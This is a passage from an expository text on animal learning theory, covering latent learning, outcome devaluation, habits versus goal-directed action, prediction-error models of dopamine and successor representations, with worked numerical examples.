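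## Do animals act on what they know of the consequences?

The original demonstration of latent learning, which Tolman had held up against Guthrie, was an experiment that Tolman's student Hugh Blodgett published in 1929.

### Learning an empty maze

Blodgett ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points. One group found food in the goal box every day, a second only from the third day, and a third only from the seventh. On days when the goal box was empty, the rats ate later in their home cages. The second and third groups' errors hardly fell while the goal box was empty, but dropped steeply the day after they first found food there.

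Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a maze that had fourteen junctions. Some rats always found food, some never did, and some first found it on the eleventh day. On the twelfth day, the rats that had eaten in the maze only once made about as few errors as those that had eaten there every day.

Thorndike's law has trouble explaining this result. In its simple equation, Δ*w* = α × *u*, an empty goal box has a *u* of about zero, so ten days of empty boxes add almost nothing to *w*. The rats should still have been beginners on the eleventh day, and one meal seems far too little to strengthen fourteen correct turns. Guthrie's theory allows learning without reward, but it doesn't obviously explain why the rats began turning correctly only after they had found food.

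Some S-R theorists replied that the rats had always received some reward for running the maze. After each run, the experimenter lifted the rat out and returned it to its cage, where it later ate. Blodgett's rats did improve slightly before they found any food in the maze, so something may have been strengthening the correct turns.

Hull's later theory shows how a weak reward could produce a sudden improvement. In its 1952 form, leaving out some terms,

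tendency to respond = *H* × *D* × *K*,

where *H* is habit strength, *D* is drive and *K* is incentive, which depends on the size of recent rewards. A small reward is enough to build *H*, but *K* stays low until the rat finds food. Suppose *D* is 2, and ten days in the maze have given the correct turn at some junction a habit strength of 0.5 and the wrong turn 0.4. If *K* is 0.1, the tendencies are 0.10 and 0.08. Hull assumed that tendencies fluctuate at random from moment to moment, so a gap of 0.02 barely affects what the rat does. If a meal raises *K* to 1, the tendencies become 1.0 and 0.8. The gap is now ten times as large and the rat usually turns the right way, although neither habit has changed.

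Hull had another reason to separate incentive from habit. In 1942 Leo Crespi reported that rats running down an alley for food sped up within a few runs when he increased the reward and slowed down when he reduced it. Habits that grow in small steps could not have changed so fast.

Kenneth Spence, Hull's closest ally, attributed *K* to the anticipatory goal response. This helped explain a harder case. In an experiment published in 1949, John Seward let rats explore a T-maze with one black arm and one white arm, then fed them in one arm. They learned to go to that arm much faster than rats that had not explored. On Spence's account, eating between black walls links part of the eating response to those walls. When the rat next sees black at the junction, that part of the response occurs and strengthens the turn towards the black arm.

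Other results favoured the S-R side. Spence and Ronald Lippitt, and later Howard Kendler, trained thirsty rats in mazes with water on one side and food on the other. When the rats were later hungry instead of thirsty, they did not reliably go to the food, though they had come across it many times. Tolman's supporters could reply that strong thirst had limited what the rats noticed.

In 1952 Kendler called the question "what is learned?" a theoretical blind alley. The theories had become hard to tell apart. In both Hull's formula and MacCorquodale and Meehl's, what a rat learns in a maze has little effect on its behavior until the rat finds something there that it wants. However, Hull's formula, *H* × *D* × *K*, has no term for a particular food. An experiment that changed the value of one food but not another could therefore have distinguished the theories. But most of the maze experiments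 changed only whether food was present or what the animal needed.

### Spoiling the outcome

In each of Adams and Dickinson's two experiments, hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another free. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated strictly within each session in the other. Adams and Dickinson then gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had earned and the other half an aversion to the free food.

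By the test, every rat had learned to press, eaten both foods and come to dislike one of them. The groups differed only in whether pressing had produced the disliked food. In both experiments, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less in extinction. Afterwards Adams and Dickinson let the rats press for food again and confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

This control group is better than one that has merely been ill on other days. If an aversion to a food makes the whole box unpleasant because the rat used to eat that food there, rats with an aversion to the free food should dislike the box too, especially if both foods had arrived in the same sessions. The difference in pressing must therefore come from a connection between the earned food and either the lever or the act of pressing it.

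A later experiment shows why the test must withhold the food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two acts in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Immediately after a single session in which this sequence earned sucrose, they injected eight rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. They injected the others six hours later, too late to put them off sucrose. When tested without sucrose the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second act less than the others did, but the first act just as much. When the sequence earned sucrose again, they soon cut down on both. If the experimenters had given only the rewarded test, they would have concluded that both acts depended on what the rats knew about sucrose.

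The earlier act seems to have been unaffected because these rats had not tasted sucrose since their illness. In a second experiment, Balleine and colleagues made all the rats ill straight after training and then let half of them taste sucrose again. Those rats did perform the earlier act less in extinction. Balleine and Dickinson had already found that, after a single bout of illness, rats pressed a lever less only if they had tasted the sucrose again. They called this incentive learning. It seems that a rat must discover that the sucrose now tastes bad before it will press less, even though illness has already followed sucrose.

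Rescorla reported contrary results in 1992 and 1994, when a single bout of illness was enough to change what rats did, even though they hadn't tasted the food again. Balleine and colleagues point out that his rats could reach the food without pushing a panel, so the acts he measured were the last before eating. They suggest that acts so close to the food are under Pavlovian influence, which changes as soon as illness follows the food. They think earlier acts depend instead on what the rat has learned by tasting the food. Their own experiments, in which rats performed two acts to get food, fit this proposal.

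Incentive learning counts more against a simple version of Tolman's theory than against Hull's. Under MacCorquodale and Meehl's rule, pressing should drop as soon as illness lowers the value of sucrose, even if the rat hasn't tasted it again. Hull could say that the rat must first gag with sucrose in its mouth, because the feel of anticipatory eating can't become linked to rejection until then.

### Two responses for two outcomes

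In a study published in 1985, Ruth Colwill and Rescorla trained each rat to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then made one of the foods aversive by pairing it with illness. When the rats had both the lever and the chain but received no food, they mostly avoided the response that had earned the aversive food. General malaise can't explain why the same rat would favor one response over the other within the same few minutes.

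Many laboratories now devalue the food by letting the rat eat its fill of it just before the test. Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2016), in *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*, report that a rat given two levers typically presses more on the one whose food it still wants. In the studies of brain damage they review, rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in attaching value to stimuli, press both levers about equally. These rats still press, so pressing does not itself require whatever makes it sensitive to whether the rat wants the food.

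An S-R theorist can point out that the rat always sees the lever just before it gets a pellet, and the chain just before it gets sucrose. Each object could therefore become attractive in its own right through ordinary Pavlovian learning. If the experimenter then spoils the pellets, the lever loses its appeal, so the rat spends less time near it and presses it less. On this account, the rat need not know that pressing produces pellets. John Donahoe and colleagues proposed an explanation along these lines within an S-R framework. This explanation goes beyond a bare S-R link, because the sight of the lever has to be connected somehow with the present value of pellets.

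In 1996 Dickinson and colleagues tested this reply with a single upright lever that rats could push left or right. Pushing it one way earned one food, and pushing it the other way earned another. When the experimenters made one food less attractive, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. Any change in the lever's appeal should have affected both directions equally, since the lever was the same.

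A stimulus-response theorist can still look for a difference in stimuli. A push to the left feels different from a push to the right, and the rat may stand in a different place to make it. If the rat had learned to associate the feeling of starting to push left with pellets, a dislike of pellets could stop the movement. But this explanation accepts nearly everything Tolman's supporters had argued for, because it assumes that the rat has learned to connect a particular act with a particular food, and that this connection affects the act according to how much the rat wants the food now.

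In an alternative model by Mannella and colleagues, the sight of a lever calls up foods, the animal's present needs give those foods a value, and the most valuable becomes the goal. The animal is then more likely to perform the act that used to produce that food. The single lever would call up both foods, but only the one the rat still wanted would determine which push it made. The experiment doesn't rule out that the food calls up the act in this way, rather than the act calling up the food.

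Colwill and Rescorla went further in 1990 with a design in which every simple pairing was the same. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, describe its logic. With labels chosen for illustration, it works like this:

| Signal | Pressing earns | Pulling earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light | Pellets | Sucrose |
| Noise | Sucrose | Pellets |

The light accompanies pellets as often as sucrose, and so does the noise. Each response earns both foods. If the rat then comes to dislike the pellets, and it has learned only which pairs of events go together, it would have no reason to prefer either response under either signal. Colwill and Rescorla's rats, however, used the signal to choose the response that had earned the food they still liked. In the example, they would pull during the light and press during the noise.

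To explain this, an S-R theorist could treat "light plus the feel of starting to press" as a single stimulus and connect it with pellets, much as Suppes combined the last turn with the card. That state would specify a situation, an act and the event that follows, which are the three parts of MacCorquodale and Meehl's expectancy. So the experiments show that neither a bare S-R link nor a score that stays where training left it can fully explain these rats' behavior. They do not exclude Hull's anticipatory responses, if those responses differ from food to food, or other theories in which something inside the animal links stimulus to response and changes with the value of the outcome.

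### Giving the outcome away

In a contingency degradation experiment, the outcome stays as good as ever but no longer depends on the act. One simple measure of the dependence is

Δ*P* = *P*(outcome | act) − *P*(outcome | no act).

Suppose that an animal receives a pellet with probability 0.05 in each second when it presses a lever, and never in a second when it doesn't. Δ*P*, the difference between these two probabilities, is then 0.05. If the experimenter also gives free pellets with probability 0.05 in the seconds without a press, Δ*P* falls to zero, even though a press is as likely to produce a pellet as before.

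Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, interpret the resulting drop in responding as evidence that the animal keeps updating an association between act and outcome. An experiment with only one act and one outcome does not establish this, because free water could have slowed Hammond's rats just by rewarding whatever else they were doing.

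A better test uses two acts with different outcomes. Suppose a rat can press for pellets or pull for sucrose, and then starts getting free pellets as well. In the chaining model, let pressing and pulling each have a value of 3 and everything else a value of 1, with β at 1. The rat then presses and pulls about 47 per cent of the time each. If the free pellets raise the value of everything else to 3, both figures fall to 33 per cent. On this model, then, free pellets should reduce pressing and pulling equally. In experiments by Dickinson and Mulatero (1989) and Balleine and Dickinson (1998), rats cut back more on the response that earned the same food they were getting free.

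Later experimenters added a choice test without food, and the rats still favoured the response whose outcome they had not been getting free. The test was added because the rats might simply have had enough of the free food. Each pellet earned by pressing would then be less satisfying, which could weaken the link between lever and pressing without any knowledge of outcomes.

### Responding that ignores the outcome

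Animals do not always adjust their responding in this way. In 1982 Adams reported that after he gave rats an aversion to the pellets they had earned by pressing a lever, those that had earned 100 pellets pressed less, but those that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. A bare S-R link would produce this persistence, so the pressing of the 500-pellet rats counts as a habit rather than a goal-directed action.

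The schedule of reward also seemed to affect whether animals acted on what they knew of the consequences. On a ratio schedule, an animal gets a reward after some number of responses, so faster pressing brings more food. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available only after some time has passed, so faster pressing gains little. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues found that rats trained on a ratio schedule pressed less once the food had been spoiled, while rats trained on an interval schedule did not. Dickinson suggested that animals learn that an act produces an outcome by noticing that doing it more brings more of the outcome. On this account, a well-trained rat presses at a steady high rate, so it no longer sees what happens when it presses less, and pressing becomes a habit.

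However, overtraining does not reliably produce habits. Colwill and Rescorla found the opposite of Adams's result in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (1985). In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, Garr and Delamater trained rats on a sequence of acts for either 20 or 60 days, and by an overall measure both groups were equally goal-directed. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (2021), Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues found that goal-directed control even seemed to grow with training. Dickinson's explanation of the schedules has not always been supported either. Garr, Bushra and colleagues varied how closely reward tracked the rate of responding on interval schedules, and the rats remained goal-directed regardless.

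Having a choice during training may explain some of the disagreement. Rats trained on two responses for two different foods tend to stay goal-directed, and a 2011 study of preschool children by Klossek and colleagues fits this pattern. The children's acts produced video clips, and the experimenters later showed them one clip until they tired of it. Children who had trained with a choice between two acts then avoided the act that produced that clip, while those who had trained on one act at a time chose both equally.

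Turner and Balleine raise a more basic problem. Experimenters usually conclude that a rat is acting from habit when spoiling a food makes no difference to the rat's behavior, but a confused rat would show no difference either. Turner and Balleine therefore looked for positive evidence that a particular stimulus controlled a particular response.

Twenty rats had two levers and two signals, one a noise with a steady light and the other a clicker with a flashing light. Each signal meant that one of the levers would earn sucrose pellets. After six sessions on interval schedules, ten rats were injected with lithium chloride after eating the pellets, to make them dislike the pellets, and ten with harmless saline. In extinction, when pressing earned nothing, both groups pressed mainly the lever that went with the signal, and to the same extent. The rats knew which lever to press, so confusion doesn't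 explain why their dislike of the pellets made no difference. When pressing earned pellets again, the rats that disliked them did press less.

In another experiment with 23 rats, pressing the lever during one of the signals produced pellets on only half of that signal's presentations in the last three sessions. Under that signal, rats that disliked the pellets pressed the lever less than the others did. Under the reliable signal, the dislike still had no detectable effect. A rat can apparently be goal-directed about one lever and habitual about another in the same session. Predictability, rather than repetition alone, seems to have caused this difference. This fits Bouton's view that animals stop attending to what they are doing when the outcome no longer surprises them.

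Turner and Balleine mention another possible explanation. Illness spoils the taste of a pellet, but the rats may have been pressing for something else it provides, such as relief from hunger. If so, they were acting on an outcome that the experimenters had not devalued.

The split between habit and goal-directed action also appears in mazes. In *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze*, Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018) taught rats to run down one arm and always make the same turn for chocolate pellets. They then started each rat from the opposite side. Repeating the old turn would now take a rat to the wrong place, so a rat that had learned the place would have to turn the other way. Of 24 rats that had just filled up on ordinary food, 14 went to the old place and 10 repeated the old turn. After the same rats had filled up on chocolate pellets, 6 went to the old place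 and 18 repeated the turn.

Kosaki and colleagues conclude that going to a place depends on the value of what is there, while repeating a turn doesn't. They consider another explanation, that the rats knew where the pellets were and kept away, but think it unlikely because so few had gone there when they still wanted pellets. That argument is reasonable but not decisive. On either explanation, the rats' behaviour depended on both what they knew about the place and how much they wanted the pellets. The second experiment gives clearer evidence that turning was a habit, because rats with damage to the hippocampus mostly repeated the turn whichever food they had filled up on.

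Some Pavlovian learning also looks like a pure S-R link. In second-order conditioning, a light first signals food, and then a tone signals the light without food. The animal comes to respond to the tone, the second-order signal, even though food has never followed it. *Do rats learn conditional independence?* (Bowers and Timberlake, 2017) describes experiments by Peter Holland and Rescorla in which spoiling the food reduced rats' responses to the first signal but not to the second-order signal. Presenting the first signal alone until the rats stopped responding to it didn't affect their responses to the second-order signal either. The rats behaved as if the second-order signal had become linked directly to the response.

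A stored value could account for that, since the tone would keep the value it had acquired from the light, but it would not account for the drop in responding to the light. The pattern also varies with species and procedure. Pigeons that peck at lighted keys respond less to a second-order signal after the first signal has lost its effect. And if the two signals and the food come in a single sequence from the start, the earlier signal is also paired with the food. Bowers and Timberlake trained two groups of rats with such sequences. The earlier signal led to food 25 per cent of the time for one group and 75 per cent for the other, while the later signal led to food half the time for both. When the earlier signal was presented alone, the rats' responses depended on how often it had led to food.

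Forming a habit does not seem to erase what the animal knows. In 2020 Bouton and colleagues reported that unexpected food could return a habit to goal-directed control. The rats could not have learned from surprise alone which food their lever used to produce, so they had probably retained that knowledge while it had no effect on their pressing.

### Habits in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi, Balleine and John O'Doherty tested the effect of overtraining in people. Volunteers spent either one day or three pressing buttons for two kinds of snack, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterward, those trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days did not.

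Other researchers have struggled to find the effect. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five experiments in which they tried to produce habits by giving people more training, and all five failed. The volunteers adjusted when the value of the outcomes changed, however long they had practised. In 2022 a collaboration between several laboratories, led by Eva Pool, also found that the amount of training had no overall effect.

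These failures don't show that people have no habits. A few days of laboratory training is little practice compared with years of locking the same front door, and participants in an experiment have reason to think about what they are doing. Robert Hardwick and colleagues dealt with this in 2019 by limiting the time to think. They had people practise pressing certain keys for certain symbols, then changed which keys were correct. People who had to answer very quickly often pressed the old key, but given a little longer they pressed the new one. The old link was still preparing a response, which a slower process usually overrode. This is evidence for S-R links in people, but it doesn't replicate Adams's result, because the experiment changed the correct answer rather than the value of an outcome.

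Researchers still disagree about how to identify a habit. Health psychologists often use questionnaires about how automatic an act feels, and researchers who study skill measure speed, so they may count a fast, effortless act as a habit even if the person stops doing it when its outcome loses value. Despite this disagreement, the division between two kinds of control remains in use. In a 2025 review of how to make and break everyday habits, Eike Buabang and colleagues treat behaviour as the joint product of a stimulus-response system and a goal-directed one.

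Experiments published in 2025 by Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues also offer evidence on how an S-R link might form. Mice learned to go left or right depending on a sound. In one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, dopamine release depended on how unexpected a movement was after that sound, rather than on how good its result was. This signal strengthened the tendency to repeat the movement when the sound came again. That process is close to Guthrie's principle and to the law of exercise, which Thorndike gave up around 1930. But the mice needed a separate signal about reward to learn which movement was right, and repetition then strengthened that movement's link to the sound.

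## Is a learned value an expectation?

Most current theories treat a reward signal, like the one those mice needed, as a measure of surprise, which is the difference between the reward an animal received and the reward it had predicted. These theories use only the amount of the reward, not what the reward is, but an animal that can be surprised seems to already expect something.

### Kamin's blocked signal

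In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin reported experiments in which he gave rats a noise and then a shock until they feared the noise. He then presented the noise and a light together before the shock. When he later presented the light alone, the rats showed little fear. Rats that had skipped the first stage did fear the light. The light had come before the shock equally often for both groups, so a rule that strengthens a link at every pairing can't explain the difference. Psychologists call this effect blocking. Kamin suggested that animals learn about a signal only when what follows it surprises them.

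Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the suggestion into an equation in 1972. In the simple form given by Gershman (2025), in *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning*, each signal has a strength *w*, and the learner's prediction is the sum of the strengths of all the signals present. After each trial, the strength of every signal present changes by

Δ*w* = α × (*r* − prediction),

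where *r* is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the learning rate. The bracket is the prediction error. All the signals present share one error, so what a rat learns about the light depends on what it has already learned about the noise.

Suppose α is 0.2, the first stage lasts 16 trials and the second lasts 8. The noise's value rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2 on the first trial and by 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16 on the second, and reaches 0.97 by the sixteenth. When the light is added, the rat already predicts 0.97 of the shock, so the error is only 0.03 and the light's value rises by 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006 on the first joint trial. For a rat that skipped the first stage, the error on that trial is 1 and the light's value rises by 0.2.

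| Training | Final strength of noise | Final strength of light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise alone, then noise with light | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Noise with light only | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The equation also predicts that strengthening the shock can prevent blocking. If the shock doubles in strength when the light first appears, so that *r* is 2, the error is 1.03 and the light gains 0.21 in one trial. Kamin had found that rats learned about the light if he made the shock stronger at that point.

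The learned strengths can correspond to facts about the world. Suppose the shock comes in three quarters of the periods with the noise and one quarter of those without it. The cage is always present, so it counts as a signal too. Its strength settles at 0.25 and the noise's at 0.5. Gershman shows that the noise's strength then equals Δ*P*, the measure of contingency, applied here to a signal instead of an act.

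As in the chaining model, though, the learned values would be the same for any equally unpleasant outcome, such as a blast of air. A theorist could use one copy of the equation for shocks and another for air blasts, and together they would predict which was coming. The equation is therefore compatible with an expectation of a particular outcome but doesn't require one.

The prediction also doesn't determine what the animal does. In the example, the total prediction during the noise is 0.75, and it would stay there if shocks became just as common without the noise, because the noise's share of the prediction would shift to the cage. Yet animals respond less to a signal when the same outcome often comes without it. Gershman argues that the learning rule can be kept if animals respond to the difference between what they predict with the signal and without it. Even a theory this simple needs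 a separate rule to get from prediction to behaviour, as Guthrie had said of Tolman's.

### Temporal differences and dopamine

Rescorla and Wagner treated a whole trial as a single moment. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto removed this limitation with temporal-difference (TD) learning, in which the learner passes through a series of states. Each state *s* has a value *V*(*s*), which estimates all the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. When the learner moves from *s* to the next state *s*′ and receives reward *r*, the error is

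δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. The value of *s* then changes by α × δ.

Suppose a tone comes before juice worth 1, and let γ be 1 for simplicity. At first the tone has no value, so the only error is +1 when the juice arrives. After training, the tone has a value of 1. The tone comes without warning, so the learner goes from a state worth 0 to one worth 1 when it sounds.

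| | Error at the tone | Error when the juice is due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial | 0 | +1 |
| After training, juice comes | +1 | 0 |
| After training, no juice | +1 | −1 |

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found much the same pattern in monkeys' dopamine neurons. The cells fired in a burst in response to unpredicted juice, and later to a signal that predicted it, and they fell quiet when predicted juice did not come. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes a further match. When a reward is late, firing dips at the usual time and bursts when the reward arrives. The paper notes that the dips are harder to measure than the bursts because a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero.

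Blocking experiments can test whether dopamine causes learning, which a match in timing alone doesn't show. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons just as a fully predicted reward arrived. The rats then learned about an added signal that would otherwise have been blocked. The stimulation may simply have made the reward seem better, which would also produce a prediction error. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) discusses a newer study that favours the view that dopamine supplies the error itself.

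Naoshige Uchida's laboratory has also found a circuit that seems to do the subtraction. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that stimulating certain neurons in the striatum of mice set off a burst in the dopamine neurons, followed by a delayed inhibition. The dopamine neurons therefore subtract what has just happened from what is happening now, roughly as the TD equation requires. They responded this way even in mice that had learned nothing in the experiment. The laboratory's study is still a preprint, and Kauê Costa, who was not involved, told Mesa that it would be more convincing if the stimulation also changed the animals' choices.

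These findings are good evidence that the brain compares rewards with some prediction of their amount, but they don't show how it makes the prediction. *V*(*s*) could be a number the animal has stored from experience, or the animal could compute it from detailed knowledge of what leads to what. The subtraction would be the same in both cases.

### Looking back from the reward

Some researchers doubt that dopamine signals an error in predicting reward. Vijay Namboodiri, whose laboratory proposed a rival theory, argues in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* that TD learning is a family of models, which theorists can fit to almost any result by choosing what counts as a state. In some tasks, for instance, dopamine climbs steadily as a well-trained animal approaches its reward. Under the original theory, the climb should disappear with training, because each late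 error raises the value of earlier moments until no error remains. Theorists have explained the climb, but only by adding mechanisms that other versions of the model lack.

Namboodiri's rival theory is called ANCCR, for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". It holds that animals look back from a reward to what came before it. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, give the example of a cue that comes before every reward but leads to reward only 10 per cent of the time. The forward probability is 0.1 and the backward one is 1. An animal that has stored the backward figure can recover the forward one by Bayes' rule:

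*P*(reward | cue) = *P*(cue | reward) × *P*(reward) / *P*(cue)

With a hundred cues and ten rewards, that is 1 × 10/100 = 0.1.

Uchida's laboratory tested the two theories in mice that had learned that an odour gave them a 75 per cent chance of water (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025, *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*). It gave some of the mice extra water without warning, and gave others the same extra water signalled by a different odour. In both groups, Δ*P* for the original odour fell from 0.75 to 0.25, and the backward measure of contingency was the same. Yet only the mice that got water without warning licked less in response to the original odour, and their dopamine response to it also fell further.

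TD learning can explain this if waiting between trials has value. A mouse that may get water at any moment is better off while it waits, so the odour is less of an improvement. The explanation depends on choosing the right states for the waiting period, and one version that Qian and colleagues tried wrongly predicted a drop in both groups. Namboodiri objects to this freedom to choose states, but neural networks that learned by the TD rule developed suitable states without anyone specifying them.

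Namboodiri's laboratory has results that TD learning does not easily explain. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, gave mice a tone followed by sugar water, either 50 times a day at intervals of about a minute or six times a day at intervals of about ten minutes. The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn, and the second only 8.8. Both groups took about the same total time, so the extra trials did not speed up learning. If the learning rate α is fixed, the mice with more trials should learn sooner. A theorist can let α increase with the interval, but the TD equation does not require this.

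Jeong and colleagues tested what makes an animal unlearn. Mice first learned that each of two tones led to sugar water half the time. Then tone A came without sugar water until the mice stopped licking in response to it. When the sugar water returned, they began licking again within a few trials. Another group, after the days of unrewarded tone A, had sessions in which sugar water still followed tone B. These mice were slow to relearn tone A. The Rescorla-Wagner equation changes the strength only of signals present on a trial, so rewards after tone B should have left tone A's strength unchanged. If mice store the fraction of rewards that followed tone A, every reward without tone A lowers that fraction.

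The study is a preprint, and each laboratory has so far found support for the theory it prefers. Namboodiri told Mesa that the new circuit does not rule out ANCCR. But both sides accept that an animal predicts reward, and they disagree mainly about how it arrives at that prediction.

### Three learners at the lever

The spoiled sucrose example shows what such a prediction can and can't do. Suppose three learners have each found that pressing a lever brings sucrose worth 1 and doing anything else brings 0. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the sucrose repellent, so that it is worth −1.

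A model-free learner has stored nothing about pressing the lever except its value, 1. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) describes how TD errors build up such values. Illness away from the lever produces no error for pressing, so the value is still 1 when the lever returns. If pressing earns nothing in the test and the learning rate α is 0.5, the value falls to 0.5 and then 0.25, as it would for a learner that still liked sucrose. The value can drop below zero only if pressing produces sucrose again. With sucrose now worth −1, the first press changes the value from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × (−1 − 1) = 0, and the second changes it to −0.5.

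A model-based learner stores both the fact that pressing the lever leads to sucrose and what sucrose is worth. When it needs the value of pressing, it multiplies the probability of each result by that result's present worth. Here the value is 1 × −1 = −1, so the learner leaves the lever alone from the start. MacCorquodale and Meehl's rule for expectancies used the same multiplication.

The third learner uses a successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. For each state, it stores how often every other state is likely to follow, counting later visits for less. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* writes the value of a state as

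*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′) × *R*(*s*′),

where *M*(*s*, *s*′) is the expected number of future visits to *s*′ and *R*(*s*′) is the reward there. In the lever box, the entry for sucrose after pressing is 1. When sucrose becomes worth −1, the sum becomes −1 at once. *Reward Bases* points out that any change in the rewards is this easy to handle as long as the learner has *M* in store.

The successor learner fails when the path to the sucrose changes. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door to a white box, which holds the sucrose. The learner has stored that pressing leads to one visit to the white box and one to sucrose. The experimenter then carries it several times to the white box, which is now empty. It learns that the white box no longer leads to sucrose, but its entry for pressing still includes sucrose because it has not pressed the lever since. The model-based learner recombines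 the steps from lever to box to outcome, finds that pressing no longer leads to sucrose, and so has no reason to press.

| Learner | Value of pressing after sucrose becomes worth −1 | Value of pressing after the box is emptied, if sucrose is still worth 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-free | 1 | 1 |
| Successor representation | −1 | 1 |
| Model-based | −1 | 0 |

A rat that passes the spoiled-sucrose test could therefore be either of the last two learners. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues distinguished between them in people. As *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the task, people first saw two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped, and finally chose between the two starting pictures. Both swaps reverse which start is better, and a model-based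 learner should handle both equally well. People adjusted better to swapped rewards than to swapped pictures. They still adjusted somewhat to swapped pictures, so they were probably not using a successor representation alone. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* quotes Momennejad and colleagues calling this inflexibility a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

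Keramati and colleagues suggest that animals don't always use model-based learning, even though it is the most accurate kind, because it takes time. Rats at a junction often pause and look from one path to the other, and they do this less after long training. In their model, an animal works out the value of an act only if knowing it exactly is likely to improve its choice by more than the reward it would lose while thinking. After long training on one lever, the stored value of pressing it is clearly higher than the values of the alternatives, so more thought is unlikely to change the choice. When two acts have equal value, the choice remains close and thinking is still worth the time. This would explain why rats that train on two responses for different foods tend to stay goal-directed.

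### Value and identity come apart

The model-free learner can't tell equally good foods apart, but rats can. In one experiment, a rat learns that one sound signals grain pellets and another signals sucrose. Separately, it learns to press one lever for pellets and another for sucrose. The rat has never heard the sounds while pressing, yet when one is played, it favours the lever that earned the food that sound signals. This effect is called specific Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. If the rat had learned only that the two sounds had similar values, neither sound would make it favour one lever over the other.

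Lingawi, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, tested whether the effect depends on wanting the food. They let sixteen rats eat one of the two foods for an hour before a test without food. The rats then pressed the lever that had earned that food less, but they still shifted towards it when the sound for that food came on. The same shift occurred, more weakly, in another sixteen rats that had filled up on both foods. So within one session, a rat's pressing depended on how much it wanted the food, but the sound still shifted its pressing towards the lever for a food it no longer wanted.

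General transfer, in which a sound that signals one food makes a rat work harder for another, behaved differently. Lingawi and colleagues found that it vanished after rats had filled up on either the food that the sound signalled or a food that played no part in training, so being full seems to have been enough to eliminate it. A stored value that has less effect when the rat isn't hungry could explain general transfer.

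The evidence on specific transfer is more mixed in people. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed such experiments and concluded that the effect survives weak or incomplete devaluation, such as eating one's fill, but strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupts it. Lingawi and colleagues' method would count as weak devaluation by that standard. But in rats, the effect has also survived pairing the food with illness.

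Specific transfer shows that a rat can represent *which* food is coming without taking into account how much it wants that food, so the effect alone is not evidence of a full outcome expectation.

Dopamine neurons also respond to a reward's identity. In *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, rats received grape or tropical punch Kool-Aid, which they liked equally. When the flavour changed but the number of drops did not, dopamine neurons fired more, as they do to an unexpectedly large reward. TD learning predicts no error in this case, since *r* has not changed. *Orbitofrontal neurons signal reward predictions, not reward prediction errors* found no such increase in the firing of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that helps to predict outcomes.

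Groups of dopamine neurons carried information about what had changed. The excitement of a new flavour might briefly make it worth a little more, but that would explain only a general increase in firing. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine release in rats followed errors in predicting neutral cues, before any of those cues had been paired with reward. Tolman had claimed that rats learn in this way in an empty maze.

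If these results hold up, the usual account of dopamine as an error in value covers only part of what dopamine does. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* suggests that dopamine's response to errors about flavour could correct what an animal knows about the reward itself, which it needs to work out what the reward is worth now.

### Habits without values

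The model-free learner keeps pressing after the sucrose has lost its value, as overtrained rats sometimes do. Many researchers therefore identify habits with stored values. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) argue instead in *Habits without Values* that habits store no values. They return to the older idea that a habit grows because the animal repeats an act.

In a simple form of their model, each act has a habit strength *H* in each situation. The strength of the act just performed changes by α × (1 − *H*), and all the others change by α × (0 − *H*). With α at 0.1, one lever press raises its strength from 0.5 to 0.55, whether it produces sucrose, nothing or a shock. Reward affects habit strength only because a separate, goal-directed system chooses acts that lead to reward, and the habit system then strengthens whatever the animal has done.

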